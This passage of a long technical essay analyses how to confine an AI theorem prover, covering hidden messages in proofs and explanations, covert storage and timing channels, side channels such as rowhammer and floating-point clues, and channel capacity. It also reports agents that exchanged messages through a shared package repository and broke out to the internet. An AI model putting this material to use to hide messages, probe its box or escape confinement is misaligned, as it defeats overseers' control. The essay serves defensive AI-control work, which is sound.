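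Exact reproduction would remove even that. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers explains that an inspector who has to settle for an approximate match leaves some freedom that an attacker can use to hide information. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce outputs to the last bit on NVIDIA chips without slowing them down. The owner has to record details such as the chip type, the exact weights and the number of requests processed together, and avoid one class of operations whose order is unpredictable. N is then 1 for any given input and seed. A rerun still checks only the content of the traffic, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a separate gateway to erase messages hidden in the traffic's timing, analogue signals and packet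 headers.

For a theorem prover, an exact rerun would establish that the proof depended only on the recorded inputs, the weights and the seed. That would catch a tampered server, or a model that had picked up information during the run through some unrecorded route. But it would not catch a hostile prover, because if the weights themselves lead the model to write a message into the proof, an honest rerun reproduces the proof, message included. Rinberg and colleagues likewise note that their scheme gives no protection if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior.

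To limit a hostile prover, the operators would have to make the prediction with something they trust more, such as a small older model or even a file-compression program. They could release a proof only if this predictor gave it a probability of at least 1 in 2ᵏ. The probabilities of all possible files add up to at most one, so at most 2ᵏ files can pass, and the choice among them carries at most k bits. As long as the predictor was fixed in advance, this bound holds however capable the prover is and however bad the predictor is, though a bad predictor rejects more legitimate proofs.

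This would suit long, routine formalizations better than discoveries. Even a predictor that left only a tenth of a bit per byte unpredicted would leave about eight megabytes unpredicted in the Fermat file. Original ideas are hard to predict for the same reason hidden messages are, so a limit tight enough to stop long messages might also stop the proofs people most want to see.

### The explanation beside the proof

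Hardly anyone reads a formal proof of this size. At one line a second, eight hours a day, reading 13 million lines would take about 450 days. Mathematicians read the explanation instead. Anthropic published a written walk-through with its Fermat proof, and says that formal proofs shouldn't replace an account that people can understand. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came with no Lean code, so their only proofs were in prose.

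An English explanation of a proof is far shorter than the Lean file and can hold far fewer bits, but it can communicate more to a human reader. A message hidden in the choice of lemmas reaches only someone who knows how to look for it, while an English sentence can persuade anyone who reads it. The explanation can recommend the next problem to work on or ask for more computing time, and no checker rejects a sentence because the theorem didn't need it. Anthropic's account of the Fermat run includes passages from Claude's reasoning, most of them chosen by Claude, and the company hadn't independently verified the mathematics in them. Choosing these passages, harmless as they look, gave Claude some influence over what people read about its work, and the kernel checks only the formal proof.

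Prose can also leak a customer's secrets by accident. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary text carries some information about a secret in its instructions or working material, even when the model has correctly refused to reveal it. An attacking model, trained to exploit this leakage, extracted full Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a mathematician gave a prover several unpublished conjectures and then published its explanation of one proof, the explanation might reveal something about the other conjectures.

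Operators could have a person or a separate trusted model, instead of the prover, write the explanation from the cleaned proof alone. By the data-processing inequality, the explanation could then reveal no more about the prover's choices than the cleaned proof did. But readers would miss anything the prover understood about why the argument works and had no reason to write in Lean.

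## Storage, timing and resource channels around a boxed prover

A verdict-only prover sends out just one bit per statement only if outsiders can observe nothing but the verdict. But its work also affects when it finishes, how much memory it uses, what is written to the logs and how much the computation costs. Since the early 1980s, security analysts have had a systematic way to list these side effects and identify which could carry a message.

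### Kemmerer's conditions for a channel

In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer called a channel covert if it used something people don't normally regard as a container for data, such as a file lock, a device-busy flag, or the passage of time.

Access rules about files can easily miss such channels. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, describes having just proved that an experimental secure kernel satisfied the standard model of access control. The kernel's designer then explained that a program handling secrets could signal to a less trusted program by using up the disk quota. This is a storage channel, which according to Kemmerer needs four things:

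- The sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
- The sender can make the attribute change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- The two have some way to start communicating and keep events in the right order.

In Millen's example, the shared attribute is the amount of disk space left. The channel is also a resource channel because it works through the use of something that programs share.

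A timing channel also needs a shared attribute and a way to keep events in order. The sender must also be able to change how long the receiver takes to do or notice something, and both need access to a clock or another time reference. Any two programs that share a processor share at least one suitable attribute, the processor's response time.

The sender often doesn't need a clock, since a prover can make a task take longer by doing more work. Removing the clock from the box therefore doesn't close a timing channel if people outside can time the prover.

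Kemmerer thought that analysts could check the conditions on access and change fairly mechanically, but that finding a way for the sender and receiver to coordinate took imagination. Relying on coordination to fail would be unwise when the sender is a capable AI. Two copies of the same model might settle on the same code without discussing it, and a box that answers one question a day automatically puts its messages in order. A cautious designer should treat a channel as open whenever the prover can change something that an outsider can detect.

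### The disk arm and Wray's objection

Some channels fit both definitions. The standard example, which Millen credits to Marvin Schaefer, uses the moving arm that reads a hard disk. A confined program and an outsider share the disk. The confined program's last request leaves the arm towards one side or the other, and the outsider then requests two blocks of data, one on each side. The arm's position affects which block arrives first, so the outsider can infer something about what the confined program did from the order.

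UC Davis' *Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, points out that this is a storage channel by the usual definition because the outsider doesn't use a clock. If the outsider times one of the requests instead, they learn the same information from the same arm, but the channel now looks like a timing channel.

*An analysis of covert timing channels* (Wray, 1991) used such cases to question the traditional division. It defines a clock as any series of events that the receiver can observe. A timing channel lets the receiver compare two clocks, at least one of which the sender can influence. The arrivals of the two blocks can serve as clocks, so the disk arm is a timing channel even if nobody measures seconds. Removing every device that tells the time therefore won't close a boxed prover's timing channels if the receiver can compare the prover's progress with some other regular event.

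Gligor (1993), in the US government's *Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, found no fundamental difference in theory between storage and timing channels. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the sender and receiver coordinate using a clock instead of a stored signal, and vice versa. The guide kept the two names only for consistency with the government's evaluation criteria.

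The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of channel usually need different repairs. Designers can close a storage channel by erasing the stored state, giving each side its own copy, or making the state unpredictable. Timing channels require fixed schedules, less accurate clocks or separate hardware. Erasing a disk, for example, does not stop a prover from signaling by delaying its answer. A channel like the disk arm needs both kinds of repair, or a separate disk for each side.

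Gligor also distinguishes channels created by design choices from those created by shared hardware. A different rule for allocating memory can remove the first kind. But if programs share processors, memory or the connections between them, some timing channels will exist no matter how careful the software specification is.

### Filling in a shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method for finding channels uses a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation a program can perform. Attributes get separate rows because two programs may see different attributes of the same resource; one may see only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The analyst reads the description of each operation, then writes R where the operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.

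This small matrix describes a verdict-only prover on a machine that will run another customer's job afterwards:

| Attribute | Run the prover | Check the proof | Release the verdict | Start the next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the proof | M | R | (R) | (R) |
| Verdict | | M | R | |
| Free memory | R, M | R, M | (R) | (R) |
| Time when the machine becomes free | M | M | | R |

The marks in parentheses show indirect reading. The release step reads only the verdict, but the checker wrote that verdict after reading the proof and using some memory. A "no" could mean that the proof was invalid or that the checker ran out of memory. The analyst therefore copies the checker's R marks into the release column, and repeats this for every such dependency until no new marks appear. The result is called a transitive closure.

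Next, the analyst examines each row in which the confined side can modify something that an outsider can read, directly or indirectly. Gligor lists four possible conclusions: the channel is legal, it carries nothing useful, its sender and receiver are the same program, or it is a potential covert channel. Here, the link from the proof to the verdict is legal, since the verdict exists to report on the proof. The next job's start time is a potential covert channel, because the customer who submitted that job can tell how long the prover and checker took. A fixed time slot closes this channel, provided the machine stays unavailable until the slot ends.

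The method can miss channels. Kemmerer presented it as a way to increase confidence, not as a guarantee, and it depends heavily on how well the analyst's documents describe the system. Gligor reports a comparison of two analyses of three internal variables in the Secure Xenix operating system. A matrix based on the reference manuals missed about half the relevant operations that an automated analysis of the source code found for one variable, and a third for another.

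Automated tools can flag many flows that don't cause covert channels. One analysis of the secure system SCOMP produced 68 suspicious information flows, of which only 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line test program, and all but one were false alarms. Someone then has to sort through the results. A more accurate method took two programmer-years to apply by hand to Secure Xenix.

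These figures favor a box with very few functions. A general operating system has many operations through which programs can affect one another, while a verdict-only prover needs to offer outsiders only two, one to submit a statement and one to read the verdict. The analyst still has to examine the hardware and everything that runs beneath those operations. The finished matrix also helps with a proof of noninterference, because it lists what outsiders can observe.

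### The rows for a verdict-only prover

The next table applies the method to the side effects of a whole run. It leaves out the verdict, which is a legitimate channel.

| What the prover can affect | Who could observe it | Kind | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of the answer | Anyone who receives the verdict | Timing | Fixed release time |
| Time-outs and error codes | The person who posed the statement, and the software that schedules jobs | Storage, or timing if the run ends early | Fixed budget, with every failure reported as silence |
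| Memory and processor use | Other users of the machine, and the data center's monitoring staff | Storage for free memory, timing for processor speed | Fixed shares or dedicated hardware |
| Logs | Operators, security staff and monitoring software | Storage | Keeping logs in the box, then erasing them |
| Compute bill | The customer and the computing provider | Storage | The same charge for every run |
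| Caches shared between runs | Later runs and other users | Both | A separate cache for each run, then erasure |
| Files that survive a run | Later runs, and anyone who services the machine | Storage | Erasure and a fresh start from a fixed copy |

Error codes are an easily overlooked channel. Suppose an outsider can see whether a run ended with a proof, with no proof, by running out of time, by running out of memory, or in a crash. If the prover can bring about any of these five outcomes, it can send about 2.3 bits per run instead of one. In ordinary operating systems, designers often can't hide such errors because other programs need to know about them. Gligor suggests adding a delay when a program receives an error caused by an exhausted resource. This slows the channel with little effect on normal use, where these errors are rare. A verdict-only box can use a simpler remedy and output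 nothing after any failure.

Logs need particular care. Gligor warns that designers tend to omit code for debugging, auditing and performance monitoring from their formal specifications because they consider it irrelevant to security, even though its variables may provide storage channels. A prover's log may also contain text that the prover wrote, because compiler errors often quote the code that caused them. An operator who opens the log to find out why a run failed could then read a message from the prover, of almost any length.

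Operators might keep an audit record to detect covert communication, but even a record that shows someone used a channel generally won't reveal the message, since the sender can encrypt it. A monitor inside the box could read the record and stop a suspicious run without showing anyone the text. The stopped run would have to look like any other failure from outside, or the prover could send a message by triggering the monitor.

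A cache, which stores recent results for quick reuse, combines storage and timing much as the disk arm does. One run can leave an entry in the cache, and a later run can detect it because a request for that entry is faster than usual. Caches are useful to provers: compiled copies of Mathlib save a great deal of work, and OpenProver stores useful code for later attempts. Operators can keep the compiled library if they prepare it beforehand and give each run a fresh, identical copy.

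Caches and leftover files can carry information from one run of a prover to another. This doesn't send anything out of the box by itself, but it can help the prover coordinate a longer message. If each of a hundred verdicts can carry one bit, the prover can leave notes recording which part of the message it has sent. Erasing the notes removes this help, though the prover might still work out where it is in the message from the date or the wording of a statement.

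### Sharing a computer without revealing how busy it is

The channels in the memory and processor rows are hard to close without losing the efficiency of sharing a computer. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argue that resource allocation may account for most covert channels in systems that handle several levels of secrecy. Such systems usually adjust each program's share of resources to current demand, which lets a confined program signal by changing the machine's speed, as in Lampson's leak 6.

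The simplest fix is to give each side a fixed share and waste whatever it doesn't use. According to Multicians, a site with recollections of the Multics operating system, this would have required the scheduler to reserve time slots for more secret work and leave the processor idle instead of offering unused time to less secret programs.

Proctor and Neumann also describe a scheme that can waste less. The confined program may borrow resources that outsiders aren't using, as long as the outsiders can reclaim them exactly as quickly as if nobody had borrowed them. The outsiders then can't tell whether the confined program was busy. A prover could in principle use a data center's spare capacity this way at night. But few resources can be returned instantly, so outsiders would have to wait as long as the slowest possible return every time, even when the prover had borrowed nothing.

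Careful allocation doesn't remove the channels that come from shared hardware. Programs on different processors can slow each other down when they use the same connection to memory. Gligor notes that giving each processor its own cache reduces this interference but doesn't eliminate the channel. Running the prover on a separate computer is therefore the safest choice.

Proctor and Neumann describe a general version of this arrangement, in which each level of secrecy has its own hardware with no electronic connection to the others. This eliminates covert channels between the levels, but people have to carry data from one computer to another, which can be slow, expensive and error-prone. The burden is much smaller for a verdict-only prover, because people only have to carry a statement in and one word out.

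The computer's input can also create a channel. When a less secret system sends data to a more secret one, the sender often needs an acknowledgement that there was room for it. Proctor and Neumann point out that this acknowledgement is a covert channel, because programs on the secret side can fill the available space and so control the reply. A prover that could fill the storage meant for incoming statements could make the box reject the next one. This adds an eighth row to the table. The remedy is to reserve enough space for every statement the box might receive, in storage the prover can't write to.

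A computer with no network connection, or air-gapped machine, still gives off heat, light, sound and radio waves, and its power use can affect the supply line. In published experiments, such emissions have carried data at rates from a few bits an hour to thousands of bits a second. Even five bits an hour is 120 bits a day, compared with the single bit in a verdict, and 1,000 bits a second is almost 11 megabytes a day. These experiments generally assume that a suitable receiver is nearby, so the rates don't apply to every isolated computer. The standard protections are a shielded room or enclosure, filters on the power supply, and enough distance to keep outside equipment from detecting what remains.

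### Rows that tools add

A proof-releasing prover adds one very large row, the text of the proof, which is a legitimate channel. A tool-using prover adds many smaller ones. These are the most obvious for an agent with a shell and a network connection:

| Additional row | Who could observe it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the agent contacts | Outside servers and network operators | Storage, in their records |
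| Text of requests and searches | Outside servers | Legitimate |
| Number, size and timing of requests | Outside servers and network operators | Both |
| Contents of a shared package repository | Other users of the repository | Storage |
| Names, sizes and locks of shared files | Other agents and collaborators | Storage |
| Numbers assigned to processes or jobs | Other programs on the machine | Storage |
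| Shared quotas and rate limits | Everyone subject to the same limit | Both |
| Papers, programs and messages | Readers and other software | Legitimate |

This brings the total from 8 rows to 16. The real number is larger, because every service the agent contacts has its own logs, caches, limits and other users. The analyst may be unable to inspect those services, and their owners can add operations without telling anyone.

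Anthropic's model downloaded 54 papers during its run on the Riemann hypothesis. If it could have fetched them in any order, the order alone could have carried about 237 bits to someone who saw the requests.

Some of the other rows have easy repairs. Many systems number processes consecutively, so a program can tell from the numbers of its own processes whether other programs have started any in between. Gligor recommends assigning unpredictable numbers instead, which adds almost no overhead. For shared files, outsiders could detect a confined program's locks, so Proctor and Neumann describe having the program read the file without locking it and start again if the file changed during the read. If the file is long and changes often, the program may never get a complete copy. The operators have to find and maintain all of these repairs, however easy each one may be.

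### A storage channel among OpenAI's agents

For a long time, there was little public evidence that anyone used covert channels outside demonstrations. Millen recounts that the security expert Bob Morris, at a workshop, answered the question of whether anyone did with one word, "Yes", but Millen gives no details.

An investigation for the AI evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared package repository in 2026 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The repository was the agents' only permitted route to the network, and they also exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

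The message exchange fits Kemmerer's definition of a storage channel, since the agents could change the repository in ways that other agents could detect. The agents were working on cybersecurity tasks rather than mathematics, but a tool-using prover might well install its software from a similar repository. A matrix with one row for the repository's contents could have exposed the problem, because every agent would have had both an M and an R in that row. Giving each agent a private copy of the packages would have removed this channel.

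The flaws that gave the agents a route to the internet are harder to find with a matrix. Its columns list the operations a system is supposed to allow, and an attacker who exploits an unknown bug may be able to perform one that isn't listed. Kemmerer recommended repeating the analysis on the code as well as the design, because the code can contain channels that the design doesn't show. A bug that nobody notices in the code will still be missing from the matrix, so designers also have to limit what the prover could reach if it took control of each component. A private repository with no internet connection would still have had bugs, but they could not have given the agents a direct route to the internet.

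## What a confined prover can learn about the outside world

Lampson's rules restrict only what a program can send out, so a confined prover might still learn things nobody meant to reveal, such as what kind of computer it runs on or how busy that computer is. An accomplice outside could use the same route to send it instructions.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, argues in *Side-channels* (2022) that designers can almost completely close the channels through which a confined prover could learn about the outside world, although the channels through which it could send information out are very hard to close.

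### Why a deterministic program can't look around

Someone outside a computer can measure its timing and emissions, but a program running inside it has no measuring instruments. The program can only compute, and if it is deterministic, it always computes the same results from the same inputs.

Write x for everything the operators give the system, including its code, its trained weights and the statement to prove. Write e for everything else about the world, such as the date, the weather and the people in the next room. If the machine works correctly, then after t steps:

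```
state of the program = F(x, t)
```

The environment e does not appear in the formula. Two runs with the same x, one in London in July and the other on the Moon in December, go through the same states, so the program cannot determine which run it is in. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, the outside world does not interfere with the program except through x.

The program can still reason about x, and ask what kind of world would produce such inputs. Dalrymple therefore adds a condition. The inputs should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI, and where atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early theory that physicists have since replaced. Bayes' rule explains the condition:

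```
odds of our world           odds of our world         P(x | our world)
against the other     =     against the other    ×    ------------------
after seeing x              before seeing x           P(x | other world)
```

If both worlds are equally likely to produce x, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If our world is 1,000 times more likely to produce x, the program gains about ten bits of evidence that it is in our world.

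Dalrymple's best example of safe input is Go, which a program can learn by playing against itself. A simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful for engineering but riskier. Altogether, the argument needs five conditions:

- The program has no clock and no network connection.
- It has no source of true randomness.
- If it runs on many processors, their relative speeds don't affect its results.
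- Its memory corrects errors.
- Its inputs reveal nothing about people or the physical world.

Dalrymple doesn't expect AI companies to meet these conditions by default, and urges their employees to push for either careful inputs or deterministic execution.

Provers need variety, but they can easily do without true randomness. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose language model suggests extra points to add to a diagram. Without a tree search, the models solved two of 26 problems when they always made the most likely suggestion, but nine when they could make 32 varied ones. A pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a fixed starting number, can supply this variety while remaining deterministic.

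### Hints from arithmetic and hardware faults

Commenters on Dalrymple's post tested the other conditions. One pointed out that a computer's arithmetic contains clues to its design. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 gives 10¹⁶, while 10¹⁶ + (1 + 1) gives 10¹⁶ + 2. If eight processor cores each add up part of a long list, the rounding errors in the total can show how the machine divided the work. With enough such clues, an AI might guess the architecture, and perhaps where an attack on the computer's memory would succeed.

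This shows that designers may reveal more than they realize, though it doesn't strictly refute the argument, because the rules of arithmetic are part of the function F. Dalrymple replied that binary floating-point arithmetic is a natural choice that other civilizations would probably make. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to have even subnormals, a special format for numbers extremely close to zero. By Bayes' rule, seeing subnormals would then provide at most 3.3 bits of evidence for our world. The commenter answered that many such details add up. I think the dispute matters little for a theorem prover, because Lean itself is a far better clue to how people build software than the way a processor rounds.

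Hardware faults challenge the formula more directly, since it assumes a machine that works correctly. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and processors have bugs and overheat. Dalrymple cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly one to three million device-hours, so a similar run would have between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults on average. A run a thousand times longer might have up to 60. Even then, the flipped bits would be about as random as possible, so no algorithm could extract facts about life on Earth from them.

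These rates cover only accidental faults, but a program can also cause faults on purpose. In an attack called rowhammer, a program writes to one part of memory so often that bits flip in a neighboring part. A commenter suggested that a program could use this to roughly time an instruction. The program would run the instruction between writes, and the number of writes needed to flip a bit might show how long the instruction took. The commenter claimed only that something similar might work, not that this particular attack would. A prover that can run its own Lean code has more opportunity to try such attacks than one that can only choose from a fixed list of proof steps.

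### Hidden clocks

A stopwatch would be valuable to a confined prover because many attacks on processors depend on timing. In the Spectre attacks, for example, a program measures how long the processor takes to fetch something from memory, and from that infers data it isn't allowed to read. Dalrymple argued that sandboxed programs can do this only because their sandboxes provide clocks, or other features whose behavior depends on timing, such as memory that several processes share.

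Dalrymple's working example of a stricter sandbox is the software that runs smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Many computers run the same contract and must agree on the result, so the contract must not depend on anything local to one machine. Developers have adapted WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, to enforce this determinism. Dalrymple warned that ordinary sandboxing products don't enforce it. Smart contracts are also much smaller than AI models, so enforcing determinism for them doesn't show that it can be done at the scale a prover needs.

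That scale raised another objection, because large models run on many processors at once, and which one finishes first can affect the result. Dalrymple proposed making the processors wait for one another at fixed points. He thought AI companies could do this on graphics chips with no noticeable loss of speed, and the recent work on bit-exact inference supports him. But a prover that shares a chip with other customers could pick up a faint signal of how busy they are, because the number of requests processed together can change the rounding. Operators can prevent this by fixing that number or giving the prover its own chips.

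Timing can affect existing provers in more ordinary ways. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs one tactic at a time. AlphaProof stops any tactic that exceeds a limit measured in real time. A tactic close to the limit may succeed on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one, so its result can carry a bit of information about the machine's other users. When several tactics lead to the same position, AlphaProof decides which to keep partly by their running times. AlphaGeometry2 runs many searches in parallel and lets them share the facts they prove, so the facts available to one search can depend on how fast another ran.

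Neither design was meant for confinement, and both are simple to fix. Lean can limit a tactic by counting computational steps, which it calls heartbeats, and AlphaProof already uses this limit alongside the real-time one. Operators could limit each tactic by heartbeats alone and keep a real-time limit only for the whole run. If reaching that limit ends the run and erases the prover's memory, the prover can't learn anything from it.

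### What libraries and statements reveal

Even if its execution is perfectly deterministic, a prover can learn from its inputs, and a formal library contains a great deal about people. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that Mathlib has more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. Its files include authors' names, dates and comments in English. Many theorems are named after mathematicians, and some definitions follow conventions that other civilizations might not share, such as the rule that dividing by zero gives zero.

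Operators can delete comments and replace names in a problem before giving it to the prover. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested how replacing names affects performance. Li took the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 Lean problems that builds arithmetic from basic axioms, and replaced its names with random strings. Five language models tried each problem five times at each of six levels of scrambling. All five became slower. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved significantly fewer problems, but three models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had no significant loss of accuracy.

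This suggests that a good prover can work without human names, at least on elementary problems. It doesn't show that removing the names would keep the prover ignorant, because the models had already learned arithmetic elsewhere. Li acknowledges that a strong model might recognize arithmetic from its structure, although none of the models mentioned doing so.

Statements are harder to clean than libraries, because the prover has to know what to prove. Someone who wants a proof that an encryption program works correctly has to include a description of the program. A statement in pure mathematics usually reveals less, but choosing one of OpenAI's 4,000 or so problems still conveys almost 12 bits about what people want to know. A series of statements would convey more, which is another reason to erase the prover's memory between them.

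A prover's training problems are also inputs. AlphaProof learned from about 80 million Lean statements, which a version of Google's Gemini model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. Even after translation into Lean, such a collection shows which problems people like to set one another.

A prover built on a general language model fails the condition on inputs before it is given anything to prove, because it was trained on much of the web. Determinism can hide the current date and the identity of whoever posed the statement, unless the statement reveals them. But it can't remove the information the model already contains about psychology, computer security or the people who run AI companies.

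### Training on mathematics alone

The obvious remedy is to train a prover without that knowledge. Evan Hubinger's STEM AI proposal would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it reasons about nothing else. A model without detailed knowledge of people should be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger also warned that the model might build another model that does reason about the outside world, and that it couldn't help with AI alignment, which requires reasoning about people.

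Mathematics suits this proposal better than most sciences. A system that designs medicines, for example, needs to know a lot about human bodies. But restricting the training data to mathematics textbooks wouldn't be enough, since people wrote them for other people and filled them with examples from everyday life. A stricter approach treats mathematics as a game. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) compares the axioms of a formal system to the rules of a board game, and notes that the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at several such games without any human examples.

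*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) presents an agent that learns in this way. It starts with three axioms and one rule of inference and tries combinations of them. Every theorem it reaches, even by accident, becomes a training example and a future goal, and it can use the most helpful theorems as single steps in later proofs. The table compares it with three stronger systems that learned from less general material than most provers do.

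| System | What it learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent of Ota and colleagues | Three axioms and one rule of inference | Tens of thousands of theorems in propositional logic |
| AlphaGeometry2, version trained from scratch | About 300 million computer-generated theorems | 38 of 50 olympiad geometry problems |
| NanoProof | 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text, Mathlib proofs and about 97,000 translated problems | 50.8% of a standard test of competition problems |
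| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, Mathlib proofs and 80 million translated problems | Three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

Only the first two systems come close to meeting Dalrymple's condition, and both are narrow. Propositional logic deals with words like "and", "or" and "not", and can't state a theorem about prime numbers.

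AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 Olympiad geometry problems, about one more than the average gold medalist would. Its training theorems came from random diagrams rather than human problems. The full system had help from models that had learned from other mathematical text, but on its own, a model with that background did no better than one trained from scratch. In geometry, then, a prover loses very little by knowing nothing about the wider world. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that the original AlphaGeometry's training tied it closely to one kind of geometry, and that extending its method to unrelated mathematics might require a new and equally expensive training run.

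NanoProof and AlphaProof cover more mathematics, but both learned from text that people wrote. AlphaProof's training data also included computer code, which is a good source of information about how computers work and fail. NanoProof's score is far below the 99.6% that Kripner and Straka give for Seed-Prover, a system built on a large language model. NanoProof also used very little computing power, so the gap doesn't measure how much leaving out general text lowers the score.

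Every strong prover from 2025 or 2026 that works across mathematics appears to have learned from human text, and developers have mostly come to rely on such text more. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) plans its Lean proofs with a model that can write proofs in ordinary language. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Numina-Lean-Agent, which connects the general coding agent Claude Code to Lean, a search engine for theorems and a second language model. An operator who wanted a prover trained without human text today would have to accept a much weaker one, or fund research into how far training from axioms can go.

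### What ignorance would protect against

A prover that knew little about the outside world could do less with any channel that remained open. It could encode a message in its choice of lemmas in a long proof, but it couldn't write a threat or promise in English if it had never seen English. If it withheld a proof, it would have little idea whether the theorem mattered to people or what they would do without it. A copy of the prover could still understand its messages, since both would have learned the same things.

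A prover that knows nothing about people can still learn to exploit mistakes in its checker, because reinforcement learning rewards it for whatever the checker accepts. While working on NanoProof, Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted invalid proofs, and they had to fix the fault and verify every final proof separately.

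## How covert-channel bandwidth is measured and judged

Some channels around a boxed prover will probably stay open because nobody found them or because closing them costs too much. Operators can calculate how fast information could leak through the channels they know about and decide whether that is slow enough. Security engineers usually call this rate the bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels—Here to Stay?*, objected that bandwidth already means the range of frequencies in an analog signal. The correct term is capacity, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication.

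### The most that two cooperating parties can send

In Shannon's theory, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, because its outcomes are easier to predict.

Now suppose a sender transmits zeros and ones, and noise flips one in ten of them at random. The information that gets through is the entropy of the sender's choices minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about them. The capacity is the most the sender can get through by adjusting how often it uses each signal. Here it is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits per signal.

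Shannon proved that at any rate below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the sender and receiver like, and that no code can do this at a higher rate. In the example, where noise would otherwise garble a tenth of the message, the sender can add enough redundancy for the receiver to correct the errors, and the message then takes about twice as long. The limit applies to every sender, however intelligent, so it is a useful measure for a program whose abilities nobody knows.

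*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected this measure to noninterference. If a sender does not interfere with a receiver, the capacity between them is zero, provided that the sender acts independently of the other users. But zero capacity doesn't always imply noninterference. Millen's example is a machine that displays one bit, which any of three users can flip. If the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times, the receiver learns nothing about what the sender did, even though the machine violates noninterference. If the receiver knows what the third user did, however, the sender can send a full bit.

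Noninterference is the more pessimistic test because it accounts for a possible third user who helps the receiver. This is a sensible precaution with AI, since the third user might be another copy of the prover.

### Signals of different lengths

In a timing channel, some signals take longer than others, so analysts need the capacity per second rather than per signal. If there is no noise and the possible signals last t₁, t₂ and so on, Shannon's formula is:

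```
x^(-t₁) + x^(-t₂) + ... = 1,   where x is greater than 1

capacity = log₂ x  bits per unit of time
```

In an example from *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996), a processor takes jobs in turn from a confined program and an outsider. The outsider's job takes one unit of time if the confined program has submitted nothing, and two units if it has submitted a job.

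The formula comes from N(t), the number of messages that take exactly t units of time. Each message begins with either a short signal, which leaves t − 1 units for the rest, or a long signal, which leaves t − 2. So N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), which gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. There are 89 possible messages in ten units of time and about 5.7 × 10²⁰ in a hundred.

In the long run, each extra unit of time multiplies the count by some number x. Replacing N(t) with xᵗ and dividing by xᵗ gives 1/x + 1/x² = 1, whose positive solution is x = 1.618. Each unit therefore adds log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits. A sender who used the two signals equally often would send one bit every 1.5 units, or 0.667 bits per unit. The best code does slightly better by using the short signal 62% of the time.

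Noise lowers the capacity. Other programs with the same clearance as the confined one may also submit jobs, which can turn a short signal into a long one but never the reverse. If this happens to a fraction q of short signals, and p = 1 − q, Moskowitz and colleagues found that the equation needs only one change, which is to multiply the short signal's term by p·q^(q/p). For durations of 1 and 2, their formula gives these capacities:

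| Short signals that noise lengthens | Capacity, in bits per unit of time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.694 |
| 10% | 0.493 |
| 50% | 0.180 |
| 90% | 0.028 |

Even in the last row, the channel still works. If one unit is a millisecond, it can carry 28 bits a second.

### Two ways to estimate a real channel's rate

In real systems, the time a signal takes often depends on the signal before it. Millen developed a method for calculating bandwidth in such cases in 1989, and Gligor works through it with measurements from Secure Xenix on an IBM personal computer. In the example, the sender fills a table of files in use to send a 1 and leaves room in it to send a 0. The receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file, which fails if the table is full.

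| Table before the signal | Signal | Table after the signal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Full | 18.0 ms |
| Full | 0 | Has room | 18.4 ms |
| Has room | 0 | Has room | 18.2 ms |
| Has room | 1 | Full | 30.0 ms |

Millen's method counts messages as before, but separately for each starting state. Write F(t) for the number of messages of length t that start with the table full, and R(t) for the number that start with room in it:

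```
F(t) = F(t - 18.0) + R(t - 18.4)
R(t) = R(t - 18.2) + F(t - 30.0)
```

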